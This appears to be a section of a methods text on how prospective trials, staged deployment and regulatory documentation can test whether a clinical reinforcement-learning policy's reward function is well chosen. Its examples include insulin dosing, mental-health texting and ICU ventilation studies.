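Only a prospective study, which follows patients treated from now on, can show that a reward function was well chosen, because past records can only rule one out. The study's main endpoint also has to differ from the reward. A policy trained to keep glucose in range will probably do so, and a trial that measured only glucose would then look successful even if more patients died, as they did under tight control in NICE-SUGAR. CAST would also have looked successful if it had measured only extra heartbeats, because the drugs suppressed them but increased deaths.

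If the reward is survival itself, a trial that counts deaths can show that the policy saves lives, but not that survival alone was the right aim. The trial should therefore also measure an outcome the reward leaves out, such as whether survivors live independently six months later.

A trial that records both the reward and a separate endpoint can help locate a fault.

| Reward, compared with usual care | Separate endpoint | Likely explanation |
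|---|---|---|
| Higher | Better | The reward served these patients well |
| Higher | Unchanged or worse | The reward stands for the wrong thing, or leaves something out |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The program learned badly or staff ignored it, so the reward remains untested |
| Unchanged | Better | Chance, or a benefit that the reward does not count |

### From silent running to a randomised trial

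A new policy should reach patients in stages, each of which can expose a fault in the reward before the next one begins.

| Stage | What would reveal a reward fault | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running beside normal care | High returns for patients who later do badly, or disagreements with doctors that all lean one way | The hospital or the study's lead investigator |
| Advice that a physician must approve | Rejections that cluster on one kind of recommendation | The physician for each dose, the patient by withdrawing, and the investigator, sponsor, ethics committee or regulator for the whole study |
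| Randomised trial | A surrogate that improves alone, or harm in a subgroup | All of these, usually on the advice of an independent monitoring committee |

In silent running, the software calculates its advice from live data, but nobody treating the patient sees it. The designer can score each patient's actual course with the reward function and compare the scores with how the patients are doing months later. If patients with high scores often end up in nursing homes, the reward function is missing something important. However, this tests the reward function only under doctors' current habits. A surrogate measure that tracks recovery now may stop doing so once a policy optimizes it.

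Once physicians see the advice, their rejections become evidence, provided that the software asks for a reason.

| Physician's reason | Where the fault probably lies |
|---|---|
| "She has a condition the system doesn't know about" | The patient's state |
| "This dose won't do what the system predicts" | The records or the model |
| "It would work, but it isn't what we want for her" | The reward |
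| "We can't do this now" | The list of actions or the time step |

The overall rejection rate is of little use because it can hide frequent rejection of one kind of recommendation. Suppose physicians reject 100 of 1,000 recommendations, including 60 of the 90 to raise a vasopressor when blood pressure is between 60 and 65 mmHg. The overall rate is only 10%, but physicians have rejected two-thirds of these vasopressor recommendations, so a designer should check whether the blood-pressure term has too much weight or takes effect at too high a pressure. Changing the reward until the rejections stop would be a mistake, because the policy would then merely copy current practice. Physicians and designers need to review the disputed cases together, with the trial evidence for each side.

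Physicians' acceptance of the advice is also weak evidence that the advice is good, because busy physicians may approve it without checking it. Comparing patients whose physicians accepted the advice with those whose physicians rejected it is unfair, because physicians may reject it more often for the sickest patients. The study should therefore log the recommended dose, the dose given and the outcome for every patient.

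While the randomised trial is running, the monitoring committee compares the groups using a stopping rule. That rule should be based on deaths and other harms, never on the return, because a faulty reward could make the return keep rising while patients came to harm. The investigators should name in advance the subgroups that the reward's exchange rates suit least. For a glucose policy, these include people with kidney failure, in whom insulin acts for longer and low glucose is more likely.

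### How large a trial would have to be

Narrowing the advice makes a trial more practical. For example, a trial of the diuretic policy from Lee and colleagues could enrol only patients who reach one of the two states where the policy clearly differs from clinical practice.

The trial would need about 1,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the estimated fall in mortality there, from 3.8% to 2.2%, at the usual 5% significance level. If the true effect were half as large, it would need about 8,000 in each group. Planning for the larger number is safer because effect estimates from records tend to be too high.

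Even a successful trial against usual care would test the reward, the data and the algorithm together. To isolate the reward, researchers would have to train two policies on the same data with the same algorithm but different rewards, then randomise patients between them. No published trial appears to have done this. Such a trial would be expensive if the policies usually agreed. If their recommendations differ for one patient in five, enrolling everyone shrinks the average difference in outcomes between the groups to a fifth and raises the number of patients needed about 25-fold. Randomising patients only when the two policies disagree avoids most of that cost.

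### The 2023 glucose trial

The best-documented attempt to take a reinforcement learning policy through these stages is in diabetes. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai to train a system that recommends insulin doses. One part predicts how a patient's glucose will respond to a dose, and another uses those predictions to try out doses and learn which to recommend.

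The reward depends on each glucose reading and ranges from −1 to 1. It is highest at about 112 mg/dl, falls to zero at 70 and 180, and is −1 for every reading below 70 or above about 219. These values come from the standard version of the risk score, because the printed formula has a misplaced bracket and would give −1 at every glucose level. The software can't have used the printed formula, because Wang and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.73 between total reward and the share of readings in range, which a constant reward could not produce.

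This reward gives a slightly low reading of 65 the same score as a dangerous one of 30. If a patient's next reading would be 150 at her present dose, the reward also favours a higher dose that would bring it to 112, even with a chance of up to 18% that it falls below 70 instead. Few physicians would accept that risk. Wang and colleagues limited the danger by also penalising the program for departing from the doses that doctors had given.

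The discount factor is 0.9 per reading and there are seven readings a day, so a reading at the same time tomorrow keeps 48% of its weight. Each gap between readings counts as one step whatever its length, so the night between the bedtime and breakfast readings is discounted as much as the short gap around a meal.

The team first had the system and 15 physicians recommend insulin doses for 40 past patients. Three specialists supplied reference doses without knowing who had recommended what. The system's average error was 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones. At another hospital, specialists preferred the system's plan to the treating physician's in 64.2% of comparisons. These tests measure agreement with experts, so a mistaken reward function could pass them if the experts shared the mistake.

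Next, physicians reviewed 40 of the system's plans at the bedside. At first, they considered about 70% acceptable. After working with the system for at least two weeks, they repeated the review and adopted 77.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to growing trust. That may be right, but the system had not changed, so greater trust would reflect a change in the physicians and would not be evidence about the quality of the reward.

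In the trial, 16 patients received the system's advice for up to five days between June and October 2022. The physician in charge confirmed the doses twice a day and could reject them, and physicians adopted 90.2% of the recommendations.

| | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean glucose, finger-prick readings | 200 mg/dl | 155 mg/dl |
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dl, continuous sensor | 61.4% | 85.5% |
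| Time below 70 mg/dl, continuous sensor | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The continuous sensor was a sensible addition because it recorded glucose overnight and between meals, when the system had no readings and so no reward. Time below 70 hardly changed, so the reward's tolerance of low readings did no visible harm here. No patient had severe low glucose, but with only 16 patients the true risk could be as high as 17%.

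The trial had no comparison group, and glucose usually falls when patients enter hospital, eat standard meals and have their insulin adjusted daily. In planning the trial, the team assumed a fall of about 45 mg/dl when clinicians adjust the insulin, and they observed almost the same fall with the system. The main endpoint was also the measurement used in the reward. The trial achieved its stated purpose of showing that physicians could use the system for a few days without obvious harm, but it doesn't show that the reward was a good choice, or even that the doses were better than the physicians' own.

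### Trials with a comparison group

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025), a later trial, made the missing comparison for a related kind of tool by testing a system called iNCDSS against senior endocrinologists. The trial included 149 adults at three medical centres, according to epocrates' *AI-assisted insulin titration improves glycemic control in type 2 diabetes* (2025). *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review, reports that over five days patients' glucose was in range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with the endocrinologists. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points, so the system was about as good as the specialists by the trial's own criterion. The review describes iNCDSS only as driven by machine learning,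 and time in range is a surrogate outcome whatever the system was trained to optimise.

A mental health trial comes closer to the design needed to test a reward. In *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned adults to three versions of StayWell, a 60-day programme of text messages. In one group, a reinforcement learning algorithm chose the type and time of each day's advice to maximise the person's next mood rating, on a scale of 1 to 9. A second group received advice at random, and a third received only the daily question about mood. The endpoints were standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, which the algorithm never used as a reward.

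Among the 1,121 people analysed, depression scores fell by 25% and anxiety scores by 24%, with no significant difference between the groups. Momentary mood ratings may be a poor proxy for depression, in which case the reward was badly chosen. The program also had little data to learn from, since it fitted a separate model for each person, using at most 60 ratings to choose among six types of advice or none at three times of day. The messages may also have been too weak to matter, since random advice did no better than none. Comparing mood ratings between the groups would help separate these explanations. If mood improved but depression didn't, the choice of reward would be the most likely explanation.

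Two details weaken the trial. A coding error meant that 97 people assigned to the program's choices did not receive them as intended, and the team removed these people from the analysis. A later analysis suggested that people with milder depression benefited from the program, but the team had not planned that analysis in advance.

Other prospective work has also concentrated on behaviour, where a bad recommendation does little damage. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports a large randomised trial of exercise prompts, and *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot of a rehabilitation programme after prostate surgery. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* reports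 a trial that measured adherence with electronic pill bottles. Adherence is also a surrogate, though a fairly good one if the medication works, and the paper calls for later studies of long-term clinical outcomes.

### IntelliLung's study in intensive care

For ventilators, *IntelliLung* has reached the first stages. Yousuf and colleagues announced a prospective study in Germany, Spain and Poland, and Italy has since joined. According to the study's ClinicalTrials.gov entry, last updated in April 2026 and reproduced in Syfrah (2024), the study enrolled its first patient in May 2025, aims to enrol 530 and is due to finish in December 2027. At the time of the update, Dresden, Warsaw and Sabadell were recruiting, while Genoa and Madrid had not begun. Only the lead site was recruiting in the period to August 2025, according to CORDIS's *Intelligent Lung Support for Mechanically Ventilated Patients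 in the Intensive Care Unit*, an official EU report.

The study is observational, and its one primary outcome is the share of the system's running time in which the staff's ventilator settings match its recommendations. This outcome can't test the reward, because a system that copied every doctor perfectly would score 100% without helping any patient. A low score could mean that the system is wrong or that it has found something better. The result will also depend on how close two settings must be to count as a match, since most of the six settings vary continuously.

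The register entry doesn't state whether staff see the recommendations. If they do, a match may only mean that they followed the advice. IntelliLung's poster describes a "shadow deployment" beside existing systems, which suggests that staff don't see the recommendations. However, *IntelliLung: A human-in-the-loop AI-DSS for ICU ventilation settings*, a conference demonstration by Huhle, Koch and colleagues, shows an interface in which clinicians accept or reject each suggestion.

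The study excludes patients whom doctors expect to die within 48 hours. That is reasonable for a study of longer ventilation, but it leaves out many of the early deaths for which *IntelliLung*'s reward is most likely to rank patients' courses in the wrong order. The investigators could still learn something about the reward by scoring each patient's actual course and comparing the scores with survival and time on the ventilator.

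An earlier CORDIS report leaves the comparison of the system with standard practice to future projects, and Yousuf and colleagues write that randomised trials should confirm any benefit to patients. They expect that the software may count as a medical device, and plan to run future trials under the EU's Medical Device Regulation and ISO 14155, the international standard for clinical studies of devices.

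### What the law requires in writing

The EU's AI Act legally requires part of this record for high-risk systems, which include most AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Under Annex IV, the manufacturer must document "what the system is designed to optimise for", the relevance of its parameters, and the reasons and assumptions behind the main design choices. For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, this would naturally include the reward function, its weights and the discount factor. The manufacturer must also describe any planned changes to the system. Lawmakers have postponed the duties for medical devices beyond the original date of August 2027, so manufacturers will need to check the current text for the date and scope.

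The US Food and Drug Administration lets a device manufacturer include a *predetermined change control plan* in its application. The plan names specific future changes, describes how the manufacturer will test each one, and assesses the risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

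Retraining on newer records with the same reward fits this scheme well. Revising the reward is harder, because a new exchange rate can change which treatment the device recommends. Writing only "we may update the reward" in the plan would almost certainly be too vague. A plan that lets a single weight vary within a stated range, and includes tests of how the advice changes, has a better chance of being accepted. Replacing the outcome would probably require a new application, and either way the old trial would no longer be evidence for the new policy. For the same reason, investigators should set the reward before a randomised trial and not change it until the trial ends.

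### A record sheet

Whatever the law requires, a designer should be able to record the chosen reward function and discount factor on one page that a physician can understand. The entries below are for a hypothetical ventilator policy.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Alive 90 days after ventilation starts, with as little time on the ventilator as possible |
| Patients not covered | Anyone receiving comfort care, from the time of that decision |
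| Terms | +100 for survival, −100 for death, −1 for each day on the ventilator, for survivors only |
| Exchange rate | One day less on the ventilator is worth 0.5 percentage points of survival; physicians' answers ranged from 0.1 to 2 |
| Discount factor | 1 for evaluation; 0.9975 per one-hour step for learning, because long courses made the Q-values unstable |
| Who agreed | Six intensive care physicians, two nurses and three former patients, named and dated; one physician dissented and wanted 2 percentage points |
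| Rejected, and why | Hourly reward for oxygen in range: it pays for longer ventilation. Death in hospital: it misses deaths after discharge |
| Separate endpoint for the trial | Living independently after six months |
| Reasons to reopen the choice | Physicians reject more than a third of any one kind of advice, or a new trial changes the evidence for a term |

The row for rejected options may save the most work, though it is easy to leave out. If the program learns slowly, the next team to notice will be tempted to add an hourly oxygen reward, and they can read on the sheet what happened the last time someone considered it.
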